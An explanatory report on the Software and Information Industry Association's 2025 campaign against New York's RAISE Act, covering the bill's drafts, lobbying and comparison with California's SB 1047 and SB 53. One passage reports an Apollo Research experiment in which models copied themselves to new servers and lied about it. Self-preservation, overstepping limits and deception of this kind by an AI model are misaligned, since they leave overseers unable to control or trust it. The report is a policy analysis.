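# SIIA's 2025 campaign against New York's RAISE Act

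## SIIA, the RAISE Act and the New York governor's choices

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The state Legislature passed it in June 2025. In July the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group in Washington, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. SIIA (2025) wrote in its July policy newsletter that the bill was well-intentioned, but that its broad and prescriptive requirements would slow innovation and might drive AI development out of New York. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the Legislature change it. The 2026 amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the June 2025 text (the June bill) and replaced it.

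### SIIA and its members

SIIA calls itself the principal trade association for the software and digital information industries. SIIA's *Invitation to Comment on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), submitted to the US Justice Department, reports nearly 400 members, including cloud providers, software developers and online platforms, as well as companies in academic publishing, education technology and financial services. SIIA's *Opposition to Rhode Island HB7895* (2026), a March letter to state legislators about classroom software, gives the same figure. AI safety law is a small part of the group's work. The veto request takes up one bullet point in the July 2025 newsletter, which also covers satellite spectrum, British merger guidelines and delayed school funding.

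It is only partly clear which frontier developers supported SIIA in 2025. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act that March, *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as examples of the companies the bill targeted. Of these five, Google and Meta have disclosed a connection with SIIA. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists SIIA among the groups that received the largest contributions from the company's US policy team. The listing is good evidence that Google funded SIIA but weaker evidence that it was a member, since the list also includes universities and a dance foundation. Meta lists SIIA under "Third-Party Groups", separately from the associations to which it belongs. Amazon, which also builds AI models, paid SIIA at least $10,000 in 2025, according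 to its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025).

None of the three companies gives an exact sum, and Amazon and Meta add that they do not agree with every position of the groups they work with. The disclosures connect large AI developers to SIIA but do not show that any of them wanted the veto. They also do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic belonged to SIIA. In June 2026, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI filed their *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026) in federal court to support Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War. SIIA said in the brief that it represents developers of AI models. However, the brief does not call Anthropic a member, and trade groups can support non-members in court.

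Paul Lekas ran SIIA's policy work throughout the dispute. SIIA listed him in 2025 as senior vice president for global public policy, on a team with Bethany Abbate, manager for AI policy, and Abigail Wilson, manager for state policy. According to SIIA's biography, he is a Harvard-trained lawyer who practised for over a decade, held senior policy and legal posts in the US government and served on the Biden-Harris transition team. *Paul Lekas*, a more recent profile from the think tank ITIF, gives his title as executive vice president.

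### The fight over SB 1047

SIIA had already opposed a similar bill, California's SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's safety bill for frontier models. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. MultiState reported that SB 1047 inspired Bores and that he used the same computing and cost thresholds to decide which models the RAISE Act would cover. SIIA's position on the RAISE Act builds on what it wrote about the California bill.

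SIIA first joined a coalition letter against the 30 April 2024 version of California's SB 1047. According to SIIA's summary, the signatories argued that federal regulation already dealt with AI safety adequately and that the bill would further complicate a fragmented set of American rules. They called its requirements vague, impractical and possibly infeasible, and objected to penalties that included criminal liability. They also objected in principle to regulating AI technology itself rather than high-risk applications.

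On 30 August 2024, with SB 1047 on Newsom's desk, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, asked him to veto it. In its *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), SIIA argued mainly that the bill wrongly assumed developers could assure the safety of their models if they faced legal liability. Developers could not do this, it said, without standards for measuring the risk of malicious use, misuse and error, and no such standards existed. They would therefore have to foresee and prevent every future misuse of their models, which SIIA considered impossible. It argued that the bill would in effect stop developers from releasing adaptable models, when adaptability is the point of the technology. SIIA wanted the law to target the people who misuse models. It borrowed a commentator's description of the bill as "an industry-wide consent order" for an industry presumed guilty.

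As an alternative to the bill, the two groups pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where leading AI companies were already working with the government on ways to test models. They thought a federal body was better able than a state to gather the necessary experts and computing power. They also predicted that SB 1047 would make AI less safe, because it would restrict safety tools and red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) and send users to less safe foreign models, and they warned that innovators would consider leaving California.

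The point about measurement is the best of these. A duty to keep risk at a reasonable level is hard to obey or enforce when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. But that doesn't obviously justify a veto. Even if tests are immature, a state might still ask developers to publish the tests they run and report what goes wrong, which would help the tests improve. The claim about foreign models is weaker. SIIA offered no evidence for it, and had little basis for ranking one country's models below another's when the same letter said there were no standards for measuring risk. The two letters are also in some tension, because the coalition thought federal regulation adequate in the spring, while SIIA described the federal work in August as a science in its infancy.

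Lekas called the veto "the right decision" and thanked Newsom for considering the concerns in SIIA's letter, though this doesn't show that the letter changed anything. In the same statement, SIIA praised Newsom for signing several AI laws, including a disclosure rule for political advertisements altered with AI and three bills on AI-made or altered images, which SIIA discussed in connection with child pornography and non-consensual intimate pictures. Each of these laws deals with a particular use of AI, so SIIA's support for them fits the objection of principle in the coalition letter and suggests that the group meant it.

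### What the June bill required

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), its drafters made it narrower than SB 1047 to avoid similar opposition. Before it passed, legislators also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in Bores's first version. In a statement on the day of the Senate vote, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the remaining duties to seatbelts and airbags. He argued that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans but no law required them to, and that a legal duty would remove the temptation to cut corners.

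The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. That cost included only the final training run, at average US cloud prices. A model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation also counted if its computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's outputs, to give the smaller model similar abilities.

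The duties applied only to a "large developer", a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The lower figure for distilled models therefore did not bring small companies under the bill. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model, but it would have had no duties unless its total computing spending on such models exceeded $100 million. Universities were exempt for academic research. A buyer who acquired all the intellectual property in a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The bill covered any frontier model operating even partly in New York.

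Most of the duties turned on the idea of critical harm: the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

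The RAISE Act had a separate rule for downstream use, meaning what other people do with a model or build from it after release. Harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This was a much lighter burden than the one SIIA had seen in SB 1047, which was responsibility for every misuse.

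Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol. It had to describe the company's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing procedure, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The tests had to cover, among other things, whether someone could dangerously misuse or modify the model and whether it could evade its developer's or user's control. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety, and send that version to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Both offices could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The company also had to review the protocol every year.

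The bill also required the developer to record each test and its results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The developer could choose the tests, and the bill set no external standard for them.

Two of the bill's provisions went beyond paperwork. One required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The other prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. Deployment included the company's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a developer could not avoid the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house. The definitions did not explain what made a risk unreasonable, so SIIA's old complaint about missing standards still had some merit.

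Developers also had to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the Division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Safety incidents included critical harm itself, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), unauthorised use, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Events other than critical harm were reportable only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

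Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. Baker McKenzie described the Division as a second enforcer, but the bill only let it receive reports and access documents, not bring cases. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one, depending on severity. The attorney general could seek these penalties for a breach of the bill's duties even if no disaster had occurred. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue but left their rights under other laws unchanged. All of these provisions were to take effect 90 days after the bill became law.

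### From passage to signature

The Legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, and the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 dates the governor's approval memo to 19 December. A six-month gap is normal in New York for a contested bill. The Legislature formally presents bills to the governor, but *The Bill Passed*, by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor actually asks for them in batches because no governor's staff could review them all at once. In 2023 the Legislature passed 839. Simple bills tend to go first and the most contentious last. Under Senate rules, a bill that began in the Senate, as the June bill did, should go to the governor 45 days after it returns from the Assembly, but the sponsor can ask the Senate to hold it, and sponsors usually do so until the governor is ready. In the meantime the governor's office consults supporters and opponents, so these months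 are the obvious time for a group like SIIA to write.

The governor has ten days to sign or veto a bill after it arrives. The count excludes Sundays but includes legal holidays, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law, which the New York State Assembly calls "pocket approval". But for bills that arrive from 22 December onwards, the governor has 30 days, and the bill dies if the governor does nothing. Reinvent Albany doubts that these "pocket vetoes" are constitutional, since the Legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, but it found no record of legislators challenging one in court.

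Besides signing a bill as it stands or vetoing it, the governor can agree to sign on condition that the Legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), the governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader and the bill's sponsors, with their staffs, negotiate the changes in private. Their handshake agreement has no legal force, although Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had stopped or vetoed the resulting amendment. The original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill, usually between January and March.

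Some chapter amendments only correct drafting errors or adjust a number. In 2022 Hochul agreed to let the state comptroller review certain contracts before they were signed, provided that the threshold rose from $85,000 to $125,000. Other amendments reverse what the Legislature intended, and Reinvent Albany notes that a powerful lobby can sometimes persuade a governor to gut a bill this way without the bad headlines of a veto. Hochul could therefore refuse SIIA and its allies the veto they asked for and still give them much of what they wanted. On 23 June 2025, eleven days after the RAISE Act passed, Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported that technology groups were lobbying for vetoes of the act and two other bills, and that Hochul might negotiate.

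## April to June 2025: SIIA's case to the Legislature

SIIA argued against the RAISE Act in an op-ed in the Albany *Times Union* in April 2025, while the bill was still in committee. On 12 May it signed *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter to the leaders of both parties in the Senate and Assembly. The R Street Institute, a think tank, also signed the letter and posted it online. The Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Engine, NetChoice and TechFreedom signed too, and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed as an individual. SIIA was probably not the main author, since CCIA (2025), in its own letter three weeks later, linked to the text as a Chamber of Progress coalition letter.

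The signatories said they wanted AI to be safe but thought this bill would obstruct innovation for little benefit. They objected most to pre-deployment regulation, meaning duties a developer must meet before releasing a model. Instead, they wanted the state to target specific misuses of AI, enforce existing laws, and support safety research and good industry practice. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025), technology groups were stepping up their opposition with a month of the legislative session left.

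### The letter and the March text

The signatories were writing about the bill's first version, which the New York State Senate had printed in March. They were right that it required annual independent audits. A large developer would have had to hire the auditor, provide unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. However, no model's release would have depended on an audit. The yearly duty would have begun when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later.

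The letter also warned that the bill was "potentially requiring affirmative approval" before a developer could introduce or significantly update a model. The March text contained no such requirement. It banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would judge that risk first, and the attorney general could challenge the judgement in court. A company planning the training run that would make it a large developer had to publish a safety protocol beforehand and send it to the attorney general, but did not have to wait for a reply.

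The signatories' complaint about fines was half right. They said the fines penalised the resources that drive research, and the maximum fine did depend on what a company had spent on computing to train its frontier models. It was 5 per cent of that spending for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. A company that had spent $1 billion could have owed $50 million and then $150 million, while a rival that had spent a tenth as much would have owed at most a tenth of those sums for the same lapse. Tying fines to spending is also an ordinary way to make them large enough for a big company to notice. The signatories added that fines rose with a company's headcount, which is a doubtful reading. The bill set a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for silencing or retaliating against workers who raised safety concerns, payable to the worker who had suffered the retaliation.

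### Start-ups and the pace of development

According to the coalition letter, the bill would most burden "upstart" developers without the staff to handle complicated compliance work before a release. The signatories argued that AI improves through quick rounds of testing and refinement, so delaying a model would slow everything built on it. They feared that customers might be less safe if developers spent their time on checklists that technical progress had made obsolete. To show the stakes, they cited New York's more than 2,000 AI start-ups, including 35 "unicorns", or private companies valued at over $1 billion.

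Hardly any of these companies could have come under the bill, because its main duties applied only above the $100 million computing threshold in every version. The letter did not name any start-up that had crossed it. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered a similar claim about 9,000 start-ups by saying that none of them would have to do anything.

A narrower version of the argument works better. A heavily funded newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI or Google could cross the $100 million line while still young, and under the March text it would have had duties even before its first large training run. So the sponsors overstated their case too. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, a May op-ed in *City & State*, Bores and Gounardes wrote that the bill "imposes no burden on any academic or startup" and that it covered only companies spending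 hundreds of millions of dollars a year, when the threshold was $100 million in total. Still, a company that can spend that much on computing can presumably afford to write a safety plan.

Start-ups might also suffer indirectly. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, argued in June that small firms would lose free technology they depend on if the largest companies stopped releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. This harm is more plausible than harm from compliance costs, but it depends on whether the bill's rules about downstream use would have deterred open releases. The Alliance also called the computing threshold arbitrary, because efficient small models can rival much larger ones. If that is right, the bill may have missed some dangerous models, but it is hardly evidence that the bill burdened small developers.

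As for the pace of development, the March text did not count internal testing and refinement as deployment either, so companies could do as much of both as they liked. The burden came at release, and the signatories were right that the bill did not explain when an updated model counted as new and needed a fresh assessment. Bores and Gounardes replied that the bill was flexible because it set no detailed rules for research and held companies to their own commitments. In November, Bores returned to the sponsors' point about cutting corners in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, adding that New York's minimum standards for cybersecurity had already solved the same problem in that field.

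### Why now, and why New York?

The signatories called the bill premature. They said it lacked a clear goal, a rationale and a demonstration that its benefits would exceed its costs. The bill contained no findings or statement of purpose, but its definition of critical harm made the goal fairly clear.

The sponsors gave their reasons in the op-ed. OpenAI had reported that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. The *International AI Safety Report* described a model whose plans for biological weapons beat those of experts with PhDs in 72 per cent of ratings. In a laboratory experiment by the firm Apollo Research, models told to pursue a goal at all costs tried to copy themselves to new servers and lied about it. The developer Anthropic had urged governments to regulate by April 2026.

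These findings about what models can do in tests give a reason to worry, but they do not show that safety protocols and incident reports would reduce the danger. The sponsors did not estimate how much these measures would reduce it, and the opponents did not estimate compliance costs. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if a mistake can be repaired later, but the bill was about the harms that are hardest to repair.

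Like the coalition, Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as health-care decisions, the public radio station WRVO (2025) reported. Its president, Julie Samuels, did not oppose state regulation as such. Use-based rules suit harms that occur in a known setting, like a wrongly denied treatment, but they are a poor fit for the harms the RAISE Act addresses. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone prepared to commit mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by another penalty for misusing a model. If a model acts on its own, there may be no one to punish for misusing it.

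The signatories made a better point about the bill's geographic reach. The March text had no territorial limit, so read literally it applied to developers with no connection to New York. They warned that the state would become the country's de facto regulator and that companies might withhold advanced tools from New Yorkers. Legislators later confined the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This resolved the literal complaint but only part of the practical one, because a developer selling one model nationwide would still have to follow New York's rules for that model or keep it out of the state. *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025) also presents the bill as a cautionary tale and calls for a more centralised approach.

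Bores and Gounardes answered that states had to act because the federal government had not. They cited Anthropic's warning that Congress might be too slow and that urgency might require state laws instead. They also criticized a Republican proposal in Congress to block state regulation of AI for ten years, calling it "abdication" in a statement on the New York State Senate website on the day of the coalition letter. In May 2025 the Legislature was choosing between a state law and no law, though a federal law might well be better.

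The letter's oddest argument concerned Empire AI, a state-backed research project involving New York's universities. The signatories said the bill exempted it, and asked why any models should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous. The March text did not mention Empire AI. It exempted accredited colleges and universities, but only for academic research, so it is unclear whether a separate body like Empire AI would have qualified. The underlying point is reasonable, since thieves could misuse a university's model as easily as a company's, but it supports narrowing the exemption, not the signatories' conclusion that the whole effort was unnecessary.

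### How the bill changed

Open States' *A 6453* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the Assembly printed a revised version on 16 May, four days after the letter. FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025) shows that the Senate did the same on 3 June. Both houses printed the final text on 9 June and passed it on 12 June. The table compares the Senate's three versions.

| Provision | March | 3 June | 9 June (the June bill) |
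|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of spending on training computing | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |
| Protocol before the training run that would make a company a large developer | Published and sent to the state | Sent to the state | Not required |
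| Harm by another person counts if | The developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | It passes a three-part test of causation |
| Contract terms shifting liability for violations | Void | Void | No rule |
| Territorial limit | None | Some connection to New York | Some connection to New York |

By June, the bill had therefore lost two of the provisions the coalition had specifically opposed, the audits and the fines tied to computing costs. It had never contained the third, prior approval. For a company that had spent $200 million on training, the new flat maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million equalled the old maximums of 5 and 15 per cent. The new maximums were lower for companies that had spent more, and much lower for the biggest developers, but higher for those that had spent less. A company just over the $100 million threshold saw its potential first fine roughly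 double, from $5 million to $10 million. On this point, the change the coalition wanted favoured the largest developers over smaller ones.

With these changes, the sponsors gave up two of the four responsibilities their op-ed had listed for developers. The June bill still required developers to have a safety plan and disclose serious incidents, but it no longer required them to have someone audit the plan or to protect employees who flag risks.

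The timing is consistent with a response to the coalition but does not prove one, because other groups were lobbying too. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) made the best case against the audits, arguing that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. It is dated 9 June, the day the audits were dropped, so the memorandum itself almost certainly wasn't the cause.

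### Responsibility for other people's actions

The coalition repeated SIIA's objection to SB 1047, that developers cannot foresee every misuse of their models, and compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every road accident. The objection had some force against the March text, which counted harm by another person if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely", even if the developer could not have foreseen or prevented it. But the carmaker comparison was exaggerated, because the bill covered only specified kinds of mass harm.

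CCIA developed the argument for open models in its letter of 3 June. It said that developers of open models do not deal directly with most users and cannot watch what they do. It wrote that if a mechanic alters an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the manufacturer. CCIA also objected to the rule on contract terms, because open-source licences usually make users responsible for how they use the software. The rule voided only terms that shifted or limited liability for violating the RAISE Act itself, so it was narrower than CCIA suggested. Legislators deleted the rule six days after the letter, and the State Senate's final text expressly let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

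An example shows how far the June bill had moved. Suppose that a large developer trains a frontier model for $300 million and releases its weights for anyone to download, including people in New York. A stranger retrains the model to remove its safeguards, uses it to help make a biological weapon and seriously injures 150 people. Whether this was a critical harm for which the developer bore some responsibility depended on four questions:

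1. **Was the harm large enough?** Yes, since the threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries.
2. **Was it the right kind of harm?** Yes, because the stranger made a biological weapon. If the stranger had used the model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, the answer would have been no, however many people died. Conventional weapons were not on the list, and the bill's other category required a model to act with no meaningful human intervention.
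3. **Did the release cause or materially enable it?** This would depend on how much the model helped. If it only repeated what the stranger could have found in a textbook, probably not.
4. **Did the stranger's conduct break the link to the developer?** It did unless the case met all three parts of the causation test: the release was a substantial factor, the attack was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence", and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

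The last question is hard to answer for developers that publish their weights. They can expect someone to strip out the safeguards, but it is much less clear that a biological attack is a *probable* consequence of publishing. It is also uncertain how the bill would have treated prevention. The developer might have removed dangerous biology from the training data, which looks like an alternative design. Keeping the weights private would also have prevented the harm, and the bill did not settle whether a court could count that as a reasonable measure. If it could, open developers would have faced a legal risk that closed ones did not.

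Even if all four questions were answered against the developer, that alone would not mean it had broken the law. The attorney general also had to show that the developer had failed in one of its duties, because the June bill set no penalty for critical harm itself.

Suppose the developer had filtered the training data, and had published and followed its protocol. Suppose it had also retrained the model itself before release, as a hostile user might, and its experts had found that the altered version gave little help beyond public sources. It would then have a good defence despite the 150 injuries, although it would still have to report the attack if it qualified as critical harm. If its tests had instead shown that a cheap modification made the model capable of guiding novices, and it had released the weights anyway, the attorney general could have argued that it was in breach on the day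 of release, before anyone was hurt.

The definition of critical harm included the conditions on other people's conduct, so those conditions also limited which risks a developer had to guard against. On a strict reading, developers did not have to guard against a misuse that was possible but not probable, even if it might kill thousands. A court might have read "probable" more loosely, but the wording was still nearly the opposite of a duty to prevent every misuse.

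The AI Alliance wrote to legislators the day after the final text appeared. It called the bill a de facto ban on releasing large open models and said the standard of what developers could reasonably foresee and prevent was "untested". Courts have long applied ideas of foreseeability and reasonable care to other products, but no one knew how they would apply them to an open AI model, and that uncertainty might have led a cautious company to hold back a release. "Ban" is an overstatement, because under the June bill a developer could still release an open model whose altered versions added little danger. The bill deliberately prohibited releasing a model that the developer's own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous in other people's hands.

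### The statement of 11 June and the European code

Lekas responded for SIIA on 11 June, two days after the final text appeared and the day before the vote. SIIA still objected to the bill, arguing among other things that its definitions of "critical harm" and "safety incident" made compliance impossible. The Consumer Technology Association explained the same complaint in its memorandum on the previous version. It said the first definition required developers to predict every hypothetical use of their models, and the second required them to account for theoretical incidents that might be impossible to track.

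By 11 June the first half of this was largely out of date, because the new causation test excluded conduct that a developer could not reasonably foresee. The second half had more merit, because the list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and AI agents take small unrequested steps all the time. The requirement of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk kept the list manageable, but the bill did not explain how much evidence or how much of an increase. Companies might therefore have reported too much or too little, depending on how careful they were. The rule was vague but not "impossible" to follow, because developers had to report only incidents they knew of or had grounds to believe had occurred, and did not have to track every copy of an open model.

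In August, Bores and Gounardes returned to the claim that developers could not comply with rules like the RAISE Act's. *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had voluntarily agreed to follow the European Union's Code of Practice for AI. The sponsors argued that this proved the claim "was always a lie". The companies' agreement was particularly awkward for SIIA because Amazon was one of its funders.

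The code is good evidence that large developers can write and follow safety plans. It is weaker evidence about the June bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because accepting the code's commitments does not mean accepting New York's legal standard or fines. It also does not answer the complaint that a single state would be regulating the whole country. A company could consistently make that complaint after signing up to rules for a market as large as Europe. The sponsors ended their statement by urging New York to "get the RAISE Act done now".

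## July to December 2025: the veto request, the lobbying of Hochul and SB 53

SIIA asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act on 9 July 2025, almost four weeks after the Legislature passed it. According to SIIA's own short summary, the main public source for the request, SIIA objected that the bill placed duties on developers before they released a model, made them liable for what third parties did with the model, and fragmented national work on AI. SIIA also offered to collaborate.

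The objection about third parties was much weaker by then because the final text contained the three-part causation test. The objection to pre-release duties is stronger for models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can patch such a model or switch it off when something goes wrong, so a state could plausibly wait for trouble and then act. But a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a duty that begins after release comes too late to prevent much harm.

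It is unclear what SIIA would have accepted instead of a veto, because there is no public record of it proposing a specific amendment to the RAISE Act. The nearest thing to one is the May coalition letter posted by the R Street Institute, which recommended a different kind of regulation but no new wording for the bill. SIIA may have suggested changes in private, but an offer to collaborate is not evidence that it did.

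Bores had asked for edits to the bill. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, he said he had given the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier and a second in December, before introducing the bill. Some groups offered "very substantive engagement". He complained about Californian venture capital groups that sent no edits and then paid to fight the bill, not about SIIA.

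### The lobbying on record

SIIA's documented campaign consists of the April op-ed, the May letter, the June statement and the July veto request. No New York lobbying registration, hired lobbyist or spending figure for SIIA has been found, though they may exist. SIIA has used an outside lobbyist in Washington, according to a registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, but that federal filing does not cover lobbying in Albany.

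New York's lobbying records would not settle much anyway. Lobbyists must register when they expect to reach a $5,000 threshold, as MultiState explains, and a group that only writes letters might never reach it. Those who do register must name the bills they lobby on but not whether they support or oppose them. Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don’t Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) backs a bill that would require lobbyists to disclose their positions, and points out that states including Colorado and Wisconsin already do so.

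More is known about other opponents. Transformer found in state records that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and recruiting people to speak up for the cause. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 of this on Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, which were shown more than six million times. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his social media bill two years earlier.

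Large companies also lobbied directly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Both companies have disclosed connections with SIIA, but their spending on their own lobbyists was separate from SIIA's. In July, Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53 that summer, so a new registration was not necessarily a sign of opposition.

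Two other trade groups, CCIA and NetChoice, had asked for a veto on 17 June, three weeks before SIIA. CCIA seems to have repeated its complaint about the rule on contract terms, which legislators had deleted eight days earlier. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), written for NetChoice, shared SIIA's objections about liability and fragmentation and added a constitutional one. Hedger argued that requiring a company to describe how it would reduce the risk of critical harm compels it to speak, and cited a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states on a Californian law about websites. That court's rulings do not bind courts in New York. The argument would also count against a federal disclosure law, since the First Amendment limits Congress as well.

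By November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) had named NetChoice and the American Innovators Network as its two examples of groups in the industry's campaign. SIIA took part, but there's no good evidence that it led the campaign.

### What SB 53 requires

While Hochul was considering the RAISE Act, California passed its own law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had commissioned a report on frontier models from a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that developers disclose more about their risks and safety practices. On 29 September, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which turned much of that advice into law.

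SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. These are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights from theft and handles the risks of using its models internally. California does not prescribe what a company must promise in its framework, but the company has to follow it.

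With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has much lighter publishing duties. It must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, and must also report critical safety incidents.

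| Provision | SB 53 | June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test of size for the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million spent on training computing in total |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | No | Yes |
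| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

The June bill and SB 53 use different tests of size, which matters for a company that trains large models but sells little. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company. If it is training at the scale people suspect, the June bill would have applied to it in full, while SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties until its revenue grew.

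SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. Under the June bill, a developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may learn of it too late to help prevent the harm.

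### SIIA's position on SB 53

SIIA does not appear to have formally opposed SB 53, though that does not mean it supported the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September lists the Business Software Alliance, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association among the opponents, and CCIA and TechNet among the groups opposed unless legislators amended the bill. SIIA is in neither group, nor is it among the opponents in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written a day later. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so the lists are imperfect evidence. But SIIA had formally opposed SB 1047, and CalMatters' *Software & Information Industry Association*, a page in a database of positions on Californian bills, records it as opposing several others, including one on automated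 decisions and one on surveillance pricing.

Lekas gave SIIA's view in a post on 17 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He called it a vast improvement on SB 1047 and preferable to the bills in other states, but objected to its threshold and its protection of trade secrets. Hochul soon used SB 53 as a template in New York. SIIA might have welcomed this, given Lekas's preference, but that preference doesn't show that SIIA proposed it.

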